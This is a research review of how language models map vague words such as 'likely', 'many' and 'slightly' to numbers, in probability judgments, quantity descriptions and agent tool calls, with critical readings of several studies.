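| GPT-4o-mini | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.37 | 0.60 |

Shorter prompts that mentioned only the speaker's goals, or only typical prices, helped about as much. All three models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so these scores are weak evidence about current systems. The method is still useful for showing whether a model misreads a number because it lacks the relevant knowledge or fails to use it.

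### Whether a number would serve the speaker better

Avoiding false precision is worth the trouble only if a vague word does something for the speaker that a number would not. If a number always served the speaker better, an assistant that replaced "a few" with "four" would be doing the user a favour. Lipman (2025), in *Why is Language Vague?*, presents an argument that vague words bring no such advantage. Lipman, an economist, first wrote it down in 1999. It rests on four premises:

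1. A speaker knows something, such as a person's height, and a listener who knows only the speaker's message has to act on it.
2. Speaker and listener want the same outcome.
3. Messages cost nothing, though there may be far fewer words than heights.
4. A word is precise if the speaker uses it for a definite set of heights, and vague if the speaker sometimes uses it and sometimes another word for the same height.

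Suppose the speaker and the listener have found the best possible way of communicating, and it includes a vague word, so for some height the speaker alternates between "tall" and "short". The result is an average of what each word would achieve, and an average cannot be higher than the better of the two. The speaker could therefore always use the better word for that height and lose nothing. Doing this for every height gives a precise language that does at least as well.

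In Lipman's example, a listener at an airport has to pick out Mr X from among three people by relative height. The speaker knows only Mr X's height and can say only "tall" or "short". The best rule is to say "tall" if Mr X is above the median height and "short" otherwise. The listener then approaches the tallest person on hearing "tall" and the shortest on hearing "short". If heights are spread evenly from 0 to 1, this succeeds 58% of the time. If the speaker instead says "tall" with a probability equal to Mr X's height, such as 70% of the time for a height of 0.7, the success rate falls to 50%, still better than the 33% from guessing.

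The obvious defences of vagueness do not escape the argument:

- A speaker who cannot see the height exactly can still follow an exact rule about how tall Mr X seems.
- "Tall" can have different cut-offs for newborns and basketball players and be precise for both.
- Learners who never see a case near the cut-off could look it up in a dictionary and use a tape measure.

The abstract of Lipman's paper reads, in full, "I don't know." Lipman finds it far-fetched that every society has put up with an inefficient language for thousands of years, and concludes that the standard models leave something out, not that people should give up vague words.

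One reply is that speakers and listeners don't always share interests. De Jaegher and van Rooij write in *Strategic Vagueness, and appropriate contexts* that the usual game-theoretic explanations of vagueness assume a conflict between them. In *What Game Theory can do for NLG*, van Deemter (2009) gives the example of an artificial doctor, which will get fewer complaints if it says that symptoms will disappear "fairly soon" than if it says "by midnight next Sunday". An assistant could be vague for the same reason, but this does not explain why users are vague when they ask for help.

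Égré and Spector object to the definition of vagueness in the fourth premise. On that definition, a mathematician who switches at random between "x ≤ y" and "y ≥ x" is using vague expressions, although both are exact. For Égré and Spector, a word is vague if its meaning leaves something open, like the t in "around 20", however consistently people use it. On this definition, a vague word can be better than any exact range. Their example is a speaker who is unsure how many people came to an event but thinks that 40 is most likely. To keep it simple, attendance comes in tens:

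| Attendance | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the speaker believes | 0% | 1% | 1% | 16% | 64% | 16% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| What a listener believes after "between 10 and 70" | 0% | 14% | 14% | 14% | 14% | 14% | 14% | 14% | 0% |
| What a listener believes after "around 40" | 4% | 8% | 12% | 16% | 20% | 16% | 12% | 8% | 4% |

The last row comes from treating t as equally likely to be 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40. An attendance of 40 fits all five values of t, 30 and 50 fit four, and so on down to 0 and 80, which fit only one. The listener's beliefs therefore peak at 40, like the speaker's. Égré and Spector measure the gap between two sets of beliefs with a standard formula, Kullback–Leibler divergence, where 0 is a perfect match. "Around 40" scores 0.65 and "between 10 and 70" scores 0.89, so the listener gets a better idea of what the speaker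 thinks from the vague phrase.

The result depends on the formula's strict penalty for ruling out any value the speaker considers possible. Many people would say "between 30 and 50", which would cover 96% of what the speaker considers possible. The formula gives that range an infinitely bad score because it rules out 20, which the speaker considers barely possible. A milder penalty might favour the range.

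Lipman also points out that the speaker could say "probably 40, possibly 30 or 50", which would be even better. Égré and Spector leave out such sentences because they are cumbersome, so their argument depends on exact language taking more effort. Even so, the example shows that an assistant can lose the user's doubt by rewriting "around 40" as "40", or lose their best guess by rewriting it as "between 10 and 70".

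The remaining premise is that messages take no effort. Van Deemter considers a version of the airport story in which the speaker knows everyone's height and can say "the tall guy". The listener can spot him without measuring anyone. But in that group the phrase picks out one person and has no borderline cases, so it is not vague. Van Deemter also grants that saving effort is not enough to answer Lipman. A doctor saves effort by saying "a high fever" instead of "39.82 degrees", but the phrase would be just as short if it meant "39 degrees or more".

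Other replies to Lipman look elsewhere for a benefit of vagueness. Van Deemter's *Vagueness facilitates search* argues that vague descriptions help people find things, because a word that applies by degrees suggests where to look first. However, Lipman's listener also starts with the tallest person, even though Lipman gives "tall" a sharp boundary. Lim and Wu's *Vague language and context dependence* attributes vagueness to words whose meaning depends on context, and reports laboratory experiments in which people communicated effectively with such words. This result relies on a broader notion of vagueness, and Lipman's context-specific cut-offs already allow for words of that kind.

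### The Aberdeen experiments

If vague words are easier to process than numbers, people should respond to them faster. Green and van Deemter tested this by showing people squares filled with dots and asking them to choose a square.

A pilot study with fewer than ten dots per square gave mixed results. People responded faster to exact instructions when one square had four dots or fewer, which people can recognise without counting. The next experiment used larger numbers and had 20 participants. Each display had two squares, and the instruction was either exact ("Choose the square with 45 dots") or vague ("Choose the square with many dots"). People took 930 milliseconds on average after vague instructions, with a 4.5% error rate, and 1,246 milliseconds after exact ones, with a 9.3% error rate.

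This looks like a clear win for vagueness, but the vague instructions were also the only ones without a number. In addition, with only two squares, "many" could mean only one of them, so there were no borderline cases. The third experiment, with 30 people, therefore used three squares, such as 16, 25 and 34 dots, and four kinds of instruction:

| | Exact | Vague |
|---|---|---|
| With a number | the square with 16 dots | a square with about 20 dots |
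| With words only | the square with the fewest dots | a square with few dots |

Responses took 1.9 seconds on average when the instruction used only words and 3.8 seconds when it included a number. Whether the instruction was vague made no reliable difference. The exact phrase "the fewest dots" had the same advantage as the vague phrase "few dots".

In a fourth experiment in *The utility of vagueness*, Green and van Deemter gave 38 people instructions that all contained a number. People were faster when they only had to compare squares ("fewer than 20 dots") than when they had to find a match ("6 dots"). In the comparisons, they were slightly faster with the vague "far fewer than 20" than with "fewer than 20". But with squares of 6, 15 and 24 dots, "fewer than 20" fits two squares and "far fewer than 20" clearly fits only one, so people may have been faster because they had less to choose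 between. Green and van Deemter suggest that the benefits of vague wording come from features that tend to accompany it, such as avoiding numbers. The verbal format may also explain the faster choices according to the University of Aberdeen's summary of the project.

These experiments measured how quickly people follow an instruction, so they are more relevant to what an assistant writes than to what its users mean. An assistant directing a user to one flight in a list can write "the cheapest one", which is exact and saves the user from searching for £43.17.

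## What numbers language models give for vague words

Researchers can ask a language model which number a vague word stands for, whether the word fits a given number, or which word it would use for that number. Most of these studies concern probability words such as "likely" and "possible", because psychologists have spent decades collecting people's interpretations of them. Fewer studies cover time expressions or intensity words. Kenneweg and colleagues test language models on time expressions such as "recently", and *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026) examines intensity words such as "slightly" when they set a number in software.

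### What people mean by probability words

Mosteller and Youtz (1990), in *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, combined 20 studies in which students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers gave numbers for 52 expressions. The averages for most expressions differed only modestly between studies, even though the studies asked different people in different ways.

"Possible" was an exception. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, describe a split between people who read it as near zero and people who read it as near 50. Presumably the first group takes "it's possible" to mean "it can't be ruled out", and the second takes it to mean "it could go either way". The benchmark average is about 37, which few people may have in mind.

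Mosteller and Youtz also give the rule that adding "very" halves an expression's distance from its end of the scale, while adding a negative prefix puts it at that halved distance from the opposite end. If "likely" means 70%, which is 30 points below 100%, then "very likely" means 85% and "unlikely" means 15%. "Likely" is therefore much closer to the middle than "unlikely". Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz, in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, found the same asymmetry in almost all such pairs, except those with the word "chance".

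The benchmark is more than 35 years old, so people's usage could have changed since. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* reports a more recent survey of people who use avalanche forecasts in Scotland. With 335 answers per expression, "possible" averaged 35.4, "likely" 59.4 and "very likely" 79.4. The average for "possible" is close to the benchmark's. The rule for "very" also fits well, predicting 79.7 for "very likely" when "likely" is 59.4. But "likely" is about 12 points lower than in Doupnik and Richter's study of accountants, and individual answers covered almost the whole scale.

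### Nineteen models and eleven words

Petridis and colleagues tested 19 models on 11 expressions, from "impossible" through "possible" and "even chance" to "certain". The models ranged from small open ones, such as Mistral-7B, to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken. The study included Google's small Gemma models but not its Gemini models.

The first prompt asked for the probability that "the event described by the word" would happen, as a single whole number. It defined 0 as "definitely not", 50 as a coin flip and 100 as "definitely", because models had sometimes reversed the scale in early trials. A second prompt also asked for a short explanation. The researchers sent each prompt to every model ten times per word.

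On average, the models ranked the words in the same order as people did, and they agreed almost perfectly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest gap was on "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and about 37 for people. The numbers for this word also varied most from model to model.

An average of 51 is close to one of the two human readings, "it could go either way", so the models may mostly have used that reading. The prompt may have encouraged this by describing 50 as "equally likely to happen or not". Petridis and colleagues tried only one wording of the scale, so they cannot rule this out.

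They also tested whether the numbers for opposite words mirror each other, by adding the two averages and subtracting 100. A result of 0 means a perfect mirror image, as with 20 and 80.

| Pair | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible / certain | −0.1 | −2 |
| Very unlikely / very likely | −4.3 | −7 |
| Improbable / probable | −8.8 | −16 |
| Unlikely / likely | −4.3 | −15 |

The rule for modifiers predicts the human figures well. Adding "likely" (70) and "unlikely" (15) and subtracting 100 gives −15, and the same calculation for "very likely" (85) and "very unlikely" (7.5) gives −7.5.

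The models' numbers for "unlikely" and "likely" add up to almost 11 points more than people's, which brings the total closer to 100. Each word accounts for about half of the increase. If people mean roughly 15 and 70, the models mean roughly 20 and 75.

Petridis and colleagues found that language models gave modestly higher numbers than people for both positive and negative words, and both increases were statistically clear. In their abstract, they stress a "systematic upward bias for negative expressions", but the evidence that the bias is stronger for negative words is weaker. The increase was only 2.1 points larger for negative words on average, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in twenty. With the second prompt, the difference was not significant. The researchers call the asymmetry "suggestive rather than established".

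They warn that a patient who reads "side effects are unlikely" will think the risk is lower than the figure the model gives for "unlikely". The gap would be about five percentage points for an average reader, which is small compared with how much readers disagree with one another. The warning also assumes that "unlikely" in a model's reply stands for the same number the model gives when asked about the word.

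Asking for an explanation made most models' answers steadier, but it moved the models further apart and didn't remove the upward shift. It also caused errors. GPT-5.4-nano sometimes put "impossible" at 50 and at least once at 90, and gpt-oss-20b gave "almost certain" a probability of 1% because it estimated how likely the text of the prompt was to occur in ordinary writing.

"Possible" was again an exception. Several strong models, such as GPT-5.4, gave nearly the same number for it every time when they didn't have to explain their answers, but their numbers varied much more when they did. The models may have interpreted the word differently on different tries, as different people do. Ten answers per model are too few to show whether the answers fell into two clusters.

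### When the everyday reading is wrong

All these comparisons use people's average readings as the target, but some words have an official meaning that most people don't know. The European Commission's recommendations for drug labels define a "rare" side effect as one that affects up to 1 in 1,000 people and a "common" one as affecting up to 1 in 10. A study in *JAMA Network Open*, described by Vanderbilt Health (2026), found that language models tend to amplify lay misunderstandings of these words.

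The misunderstandings can be large. German students whom Bocklisch and colleagues surveyed about work tasks put *selten* ("rarely" or "infrequently") at 19 cases in 100, which is 190 times the official upper limit for a "rare" side effect. An assistant explaining a drug leaflet should therefore use the official definition, and preferably give the number too, because the patient will probably have the everyday meaning in mind.

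### From a number to a word and back

Petridis and colleagues used their third prompt to test whether each model is self-consistent. They drew a random number from 0 to 100, say 85, and asked the model for a word or short phrase that describes this probability. In a separate query, they asked which number that phrase stands for. If the model answered "very likely" to the first query and 90 to the second, the error was 5 points. They did this 150 times per model.

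Some error is unavoidable, because a model that uses only a few different numbers has to round. Suppose it only ever answers 12.5, 37.5, 62.5 or 87.5. Each of these covers a stretch of 25 points, and the average distance from a random number in the stretch to its middle is 6.25. In general, the lowest possible average error for a model that uses k different numbers is 25/k. A model that ignored the question and always answered 50 would have k = 1 and an average error of 25. Some of the results were:

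| Model | Different numbers used (k) | Lowest possible error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15 | 1.7 | 9.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20 | 1.3 | 20.7 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 10 | 2.5 | 26.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 8 | 3.1 | 27.0 |

The first three models used equally many numbers, so the differences between them come from how consistently they used those numbers. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same developer. In the GPT-5 family, the error was 4.6 for GPT-5, 9.0 for GPT-5.4-mini and 26.8 for GPT-5.4-nano.

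Four of the 19 models did worse than always answering 50. Mistral-7B's answers did not match the starting numbers reliably better than the same answers randomly shuffled. In five tries, Gemma 4 8B often chose about three different words for the same number, while GPT-5.4 nearly always chose the same one.

This test measures whether a model is consistent with itself, not whether it agrees with people, so a model that called 90% "unlikely" and then read "unlikely" as 90% would have no error. There is no human score for comparison, but people would not score perfectly either, since Bocklisch and colleagues could match only 42% of the students' values for "often" back to that word. The errors still matter for systems in which a small model turns "likely" into a number and later turns the number back into a word, because the resulting probability can be very different from the one the user expressed.

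### When the model knows whether the statement is true

In conversation, people usually use a probability word to describe a specific claim. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can report how sure a speaker is without mixing in their own information about the claim. They used 14 expressions in sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and asked how probable the speaker thought the claim was.

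The researchers first gave such sentences to 94 people in the United States. The claims concerned unknown people and events, such as whether someone's boss has two pets, so that nobody could know the answer. Each answer was a multiple of 5 from 0 to 100. The researchers scored every answer by the percentage of people who had chosen the same number for that expression. Someone who always gave the most popular number would score 27.6. Individual people averaged 17.6 because they disagreed with one another.

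Seven of the ten models scored significantly better than individual people, with Gemini at 25.4 and GPT-4 at 24.4. These models were good at guessing what an unknown speaker means, which an assistant needs to do when choosing a default interpretation. But a model can score well by giving the most popular answer every time, and the models' answers varied much less than people's. In this report's terms, they were well calibrated in centre but not in spread. Adding randomness to GPT-4's answers did not correct the spread.

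In a second set of sentences, the claims were either well-known facts or obvious errors. For example, the model might have to estimate how sure Maria is if she "believes it is possible" that the capital of Peru is Lima, or that it is Quito. Maria's words are the same in both cases, so her confidence should be about the same.

The six best models' numbers averaged 7 points lower for the false statements, a much larger gap than people showed. The gap was 49.5 points for "possible", compared with about 6 for "uncertain". It appeared again with 400 more statements from school science questions, ranging from 6 to 17 points for every model except the smallest, Gemma 2B.

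People are right more often than wrong about easy facts, so the truth of a claim is weak evidence that the speaker is confident. That could justify a small shift, but hardly a gap of 50 points. "Possible" may be the worst case because its meaning is so broad that other information can easily determine the number.

The same thing can happen without any numbers. In June 2024, the researchers asked ChatGPT to write headlines for two similar passages, each about scientists who believed a claim was "probable". In the headline about human activity being the main driver of climate change, scientists "conclude" that it is. In the headline about early vaccination and autism, a study only "suggests" a "possible" link. The vaccination claim is false, but the headline still misreports what the passage says the scientists believed. An assistant that summarises a user's messages could turn a supplier's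 "a delay is possible" into a near-certainty if the model rates a delay as likely.

All ten models date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the effect in current models is unknown. Petridis and colleagues could not have detected the effect because their prompts contained only the vague word, with no speaker or claim.

### Prompts in English and Chinese

*An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared the numbers models gave for 17 probability expressions with answers from 123 people. GPT-3.5 differed significantly from people on 11 expressions and GPT-4 on 12. GPT-4's median differed from the human median by 15 points for "likely" and 10 for "unlikely", but matched it for "almost certain" and "about even".

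GPT-3.5 was closer to people overall than GPT-4. Belem and colleagues found the reverse for the corresponding models, with ChatGPT at 19.7 and GPT-4 at 24.4. Such rankings evidently depend on the sentences, the human sample and the scoring method, so they are little help in choosing a model for an assistant.

Tang and colleagues also translated the prompts into Chinese. This had a large effect for some expressions, though their introduction describes the effect as minor. For "we doubt", the medians in the two languages differed by 65 points for GPT-3.5 and by 40 for GPT-4. Translation might explain this, since a common Chinese verb for "doubt", *huáiyí*, can also mean "suspect". If the prompts used it, the models may have read "we doubt it will rain" as "we suspect it will rain". Harris and colleagues had a similar problem with the official Chinese word for "unlikely", which turned out to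 mean "impossible".

Kejriwal writes in Fortune (2026) that the estimates "often shifted" with the language, which is stronger than the wording in the 2024 paper. Kejriwal also writes that the estimates often became more rigid when "he" changed to "she". The 2024 paper found hardly any significant difference between the two pronouns, though it found that the models' answers varied less than people's when a prompt mentioned either. The study has since appeared in *npj Complexity*, and the published version may differ from the earlier one.

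Neither version of the claim shows that the models were wrong in Chinese. All the human answers in the comparison came from the same 123 people, and a model that gives different numbers in Chinese may be matching Chinese speakers. Testing this would require a sample of Chinese speakers to answer the same prompts.

### What a model's own hedges predict

In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) study how often a model's answers are correct when it adds "very likely" to them. This is a different question from what the model takes the phrase to mean when someone else uses it.

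They first built a table of human readings for 115 phrases from earlier research. They then had models answer test questions while expressing uncertainty in words, extracted the phrases from each answer and recorded whether the answer was correct. Their method, VOCAL, gives each phrase a number from 0 to 1, chosen so that the average for the phrases in an answer predicts as well as possible whether the answer is right. For GPT-4o on a set of science questions, some of the results were:

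| Phrase in the answer | Fitted to GPT-4o's correctness | People's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Almost certain | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Very likely | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| Likely | 0.00 | 0.66 |

The fitted 0.00 in the last row means only that GPT-4o's own answers to these questions tended to be wrong when it used the word "likely". It does not mean that GPT-4o understands "likely" as "impossible". In the study by Belem and colleagues, the same model interpreted other people's words in a fairly human way.

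Even that conclusion is tentative, because the fit used 300 training questions from each test set and a rare phrase may occur in only a few answers. To make the estimates more stable, Duan and colleagues move the numbers for similar phrases closer together, but they measure similarity by shared three-character sequences. By that measure "likely" is closer to "unlikely" than to "very likely", which could have lowered the number for "likely". The adjustment is weak, so this is at most part of the explanation.

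The human table still separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and test. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics problems, where a right answer scored higher than a wrong one only 41% of the time, against 50% by chance. The fitted numbers raised this to about 60%.

These results undercut the assumption behind the warning about "side effects are unlikely". The number a model gives for a word may not match how it uses that word to hedge. To learn how reliable an assistant's "probably" is, one has to check its answers rather than ask it to define the word.

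### "Few" and "many" in text

Quantity words are harder to test, because what counts as "many" depends on the comparison class and on what the speaker could have said instead. *Pragmatic Reasoning Unlocks Quantifier Semantics for Foundation Models* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2023) avoided part of this problem by collecting Wikipedia sentences that contain an exact percentage. Annotators rewrote the sentences with words such as "few" and "most", and models had to recover the percentage range from the word.

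The researchers compared two ways of getting the range. One used only how well each percentage fit the sentence, and the other added reasoning about the speaker's choice of word, as van Tiel and colleagues did for red circles. The second did 20% better with no extra training. As with the kettle prices that Tsvilodub and colleagues studied, the information was already in the model, and a better procedure brought it out.

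In another text-only study from 2024, Enyan and colleagues gave models a count and a total, such as 234 yellow balls out of 500, and asked whether "many" of the balls were yellow. The models' answers matched people's more closely for exact expressions, such as "more than half", than for vague ones, according to *VAQUUM* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2025).

### The same model tested in three ways

For their own study, Wong and colleagues used photographs, which provide context without an explicit number. They collected 1,089 images showing between 2 and 100 objects of one kind, such as apples or birds. They then had 203 native English speakers rate how accurately statements like "There are a few apples in the image" described the images, which produced 20,300 ratings. Each statement used "few", "a few", "some", "many", "a lot of" or no quantity word.

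People's ratings of "many" and "a lot of" rose with the number of objects and were almost identical. Ratings of "few" and "a few" fell, and those of "some" fell more slowly. The objects' real-life size also had a small effect, as people accepted "many" at lower numbers when the objects were bigger.

The researchers then tested five open models that accept images, in three ways:

1. They asked "How would you describe the amount of apples in the image?" and measured the probability that the model assigned to each statement as a reply.
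2. They asked the model to rate each statement's accuracy from 0 to 100, much as the people had done.
3. They listed all the statements and measured which one the model favoured in a multiple-choice question.

The correlations with people's ratings for the first and third methods show how much the method matters:

| | "A few", as a reply | "A few", multiple choice | "Many", as a reply | "Many", multiple choice |
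|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Molmo | 0.20 | 0.31 | −0.17 | 0.28 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.04 | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

Molmo seems not to understand "many" when tested with the first method, where its probabilities correlate slightly negatively with people's ratings, but it does fairly well with the third. The first method's results also depend on the question. The models' probabilities no longer resembled people's ratings when the researchers asked for a description of the image without mentioning the amount in the question.

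The second method gave the least human-like results. Two models mostly failed to produce numbers, and the other three gave mainly ratings near 0 or 100, as if each statement were either true or false. They accepted "some" for any number of objects, perhaps because they applied its logical meaning, "at least one". People rated "some" lower as the number of objects grew, presumably because "many" then became the better word.

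People are more consistent. Reagan and colleagues asked for the best number for each probability expression, the range of numbers it could cover, and the expressions that suit a given number, and the three sets of answers agreed closely. Because models are less consistent, a membership function obtained by asking a model for ratings may be a poor guide to how that model uses the word. Wong and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions, because the ratings depend on that stage more than the reply probabilities do. The five models were small and are now old, but for any model, a result from one kind of question needs checking with another.

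### Seeing a quantity and naming it

A model that calls 20 birds "a few" may have misjudged the word or miscounted the birds. To tell these errors apart, Montero, Moskvina and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification and Object Perception in Multimodal Large Language Models*, asked two questions about each picture. The pictures contained 100 shapes, some black squares and the rest white circles. Participants chose "a few", "some", "many" or "most" to describe the squares, and picked the approximate percentage of shapes that were squares, in steps of ten.

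The researchers tested 240 people, 40 for each of six languages, and five models. Two of the models were "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering (o4-mini and GLM-4.6V), and three were "instruct" models, which answer directly (GPT-4o, Gemma 3 and Molmo 2). They ran the test 40 times on each model.

The thinking models estimated the percentages almost as well as people, while the instruct models tended to underestimate them when more than half of the shapes were squares. The thinking models also mostly ordered the four words as people do, but the instruct models mostly did not. GPT-4o used "most" for less than half of the shapes.

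Both kinds of model differed from people in the percentages they associated with each word. For "most", the most common percentage was 91–100% for people and between 51% and 70% for the thinking models. For "many", the middle half of answers ran from 40% to 80% for people and from 30% to 50% for the thinking models.

Few people would say that "most" means 95%, but the participants had only four words to choose from, without "almost all" or "all", so "most" was the best fit for a picture full of squares. The gap between the instruct models and people may also come partly from the models misjudging the pictures. A model that underestimates large percentages will rarely report 91–100%, so its use of "most" cannot peak there, whatever it takes the word to mean. This explanation is weaker for the thinking models, whose estimates were close to people's.

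In a further test, the thinking models were closer to people than the peaks suggest. In English, Greek, Spanish and Italian, the effect of the percentage on their choice of "most" did not differ significantly from its effect on people's choice. Both kinds of model had more difficulty with "many" and "some" in most of the languages.

The models also varied between languages where people did not. GLM-4.6V chose mainly "a few" and "most" in Greek but mainly "some" and "most" in Catalan. Conversely, Catalan speakers used *uns quants* ("a few") and *alguns* ("some") for the same range of percentages, and individuals disagreed about which was lower, but o4-mini kept the two apart as it did in the other languages. The models did not match people most closely in English, so a model that uses "many" well in English may still misuse the Catalan *molts* or the Spanish *muchos*.

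## What models do when a vague word must become an action

A model explaining "slightly" can answer "perhaps 5 or 10%" and let the reader decide. An agent told to increase a budget slightly must choose one number for the tool call that changes the budget. Time formats such as TimeML, or the one in *A Semantic Parsing Framework for End-to-End Time Normalization* (2025), can leave the number blank, but timers and budget fields usually require one.

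The action also depends on the current state of the system, which a definition of the word can ignore. Adding five percentage points to a budget share increases it by half if the share is 10%, and brings it to the 100% limit if the share is 95%.

The user may never see the choice a model makes. In an example from *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a user asks an agent to add a company to a stock watchlist without saying which one. The agent picks Apple. When the user then names Zeta Corp, the agent adds that as well, and Apple stays on the list. This request lacked a name rather than using a vague word, but a number chosen for "slightly" can remain in a system the same way.

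Software can also change the number after the model has chosen it. *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots* (2026) describes a voice-controlled robot whose language model tended to pick very low speeds for unclear commands. "Dance" might give 0.05 metres per second, but the robot stands in place below about 0.15. The developers therefore added a rule that raises any speed between 0 and 0.20 to 0.25. The rule leaves 0.20 itself unchanged, so the robot walks faster when the model picks 0.19 than when it picks 0.20. The operator can see the result and correct it with the next command.

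### Ten ways to ask for more

The most detailed test of vague words in tool calls is *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, a May 2026 paper by Daniel Tabach of the Georgia Institute of Technology. Tabach tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, in a simulated workplace where each job role divides its time among three tasks. The shares had to add up to 100%, and the model could change them only through a tool that takes exact numbers. Tabach asked it to give more time to one task, innovation, and varied the word for how much more.

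Tabach arranged ten words in six steps from weak to strong: "slightly" and "marginally"; "somewhat" and "mildly"; "moderately"; "considerably" and "substantially"; "significantly"; "drastically" and "dramatically". Tabach devised this order by drawing on a standard English grammar, but only "slightly", "somewhat" and "mildly" appear in that grammar's lists.

Some prompts gave no starting level, as in "Architects should spend slightly more time on innovation". Others included the current share, one of ten values from 0% to 89%, with an instruction to "slightly increase" it. Tabach ran every prompt 30 times at temperature 0, the least random setting, and 30 times at 0.7. The total was 6,620 runs, including 20 control runs with exact numbers, which the model entered correctly.

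Without a starting level, the ten words produced only five different medians at temperature 0:

| Word | Median share for innovation |
|---|---|
| Slightly, marginally, somewhat, mildly | 50% |
| Moderately | 45% |
| Considerably, substantially, significantly | 60% to 70% |
| Drastically, dramatically | 70% |

The model gave exactly 50% in all 120 runs with the four weakest words. "Moderately" produced a lower percentage, possibly because the model took it as advice to keep things moderate. Tabach suggests that 50% may be a hedge, either because it is common in training data or because it commits the model to little.

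In the simulation, a separate program calculated the financial result of each allocation. The result worsened by about $424,000 after "moderately" and by about $675,000 after "drastically". The dollar amounts are invented, but they show how the choice of adverb can affect an outcome the user cares about.

### How the starting level overtook the word

The word made a large difference when the prompt gave a low starting level. From 0% or 5%, the five stronger words led to a share about 40 points higher than the five weaker ones. The gap was 5 points from a starting level of 50% and disappeared at 75%, where every word had a median of 80%.

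Tabach also measured how much of the variation in the model's answers the word and the starting level each accounted for on their own. For starting levels up to 25%, the word accounted for 65% and the starting level for 13%. From 32% to 75%, the word accounted for 7% and the starting level for 88%. Tabach chose where to split the starting levels after seeing the results.

These percentages make the reversal look more surprising than it is, because they describe the final share, which includes the starting level, and not the change. If a person always added 5 points for a weak word and 20 for a strong one, the words would have fixed meanings, but the starting level would still account for about 91% of the variance in that person's final shares across Tabach's nine starting levels up to 75%. The shrinking gap between weak and strong words is better evidence because it concerns the size of the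 increase. A user who asked for a "drastic" increase from 75% got the same 5 points as one who asked for a "slight" increase, although 25 points remained.

At 89%, the model sometimes stopped acting. At temperature 0, the 30 runs for each word went like this:

| Word | What the model did |
|---|---|
| Slightly, marginally, somewhat, mildly, moderately | Made a small increase every time |
| Considerably, substantially, significantly | Changed nothing in any run |
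| Dramatically | Changed nothing in 29 runs |
| Drastically | Increased the share in 28 runs, to a median of 91.2% |

When the model changed nothing, it wrote a reply instead, usually pointing out that the shares must add up to 100%. Tabach's explanation is that strong words imply an increase too large to fit within 100%, whereas "drastically" works like "as much as possible", which the model can always do. This explains only part of the pattern. From 75%, the model had already reduced "substantially" to an increase of 5 points, so it is unclear why it refused to make a smaller increase from 89%. The explanation also works only if "drastically" and "dramatically" mean quite different things, which few English speakers would expect.

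### Which findings hold up

The finding that ten words gave five medians is the weakest. Nobody can work out "slightly more" without knowing the starting level, which these prompts did not give. An answer of 50% might have been a huge increase or even a cut. The experiment also had no prompt that asked for more innovation without an intensity word, so 50% may be the model's response to any such request. When the model was told that the share was between 0% and 10%, its answers followed Tabach's order more closely, with a rank correlation above 0.91, compared with 0.85 without that information.

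Giving several words the same number is not necessarily a mistake either. The study had no human participants, and people might also treat "slightly" and "marginally" as the same. Students in a study by Bocklisch and colleagues hardly distinguished "occasionally" from "sometimes".

The 6,620 runs provide little evidence of how far the results generalise because, apart from the controls, they cover only 110 different prompts. At temperature 0, all 30 repetitions gave the same value for about three quarters of the prompts with a starting level. This shows that the model is consistent in this task, but not what another model would do, or what this one would do if asked for a decrease, which Tabach did not test.

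Two findings hold despite these objections for the model that Tabach tested. "Slightly" and "drastically" led to the same result from a starting point of 75%, and no survey is needed to show that people who choose such different words want different things. Near the limit, replacing one strong word with another determined whether the model acted at all. Raising the temperature to 0.7 did not remove either pattern, though the number of runs at 89% without any action fell from 121 to 103 out of 300.

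Tabach plans to repeat the experiment with other models, including GPT-4o and Gemini Flash, and with people. No replication seems to have appeared by early December 2026. *LLM Granularity for On-the-Fly Robot Control* (2024) provides the closest earlier evidence. It reports that a wheeled robot controlled by a language model ended up far from its intended position after commands without numbers, and much closer after commands with them. But a command like "move forward a bit" has no single correct end point, so the size of the error depends partly on the end point the researchers had in mind.

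### Choosing how long to wait

An agent asked to "check back in a while" must choose a delay. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reproduces instructions for a tool that a coding agent uses when a user starts a repeating task without saying how often to run it. Under these instructions, the model should consider what it is waiting for as well as how long to sleep. If an automated test takes about eight minutes, the agent should wait roughly 270 seconds twice instead of checking every 60 seconds, because every check uses processing. The software enforces a minimum delay of 60 seconds, whatever the model enters.

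This is a sensible way to choose a number, but neither the cost of each check nor the minimum reflects what the user meant. If the user wanted to hear back before a meeting, the number should depend on when the meeting starts, not on how long the test takes.

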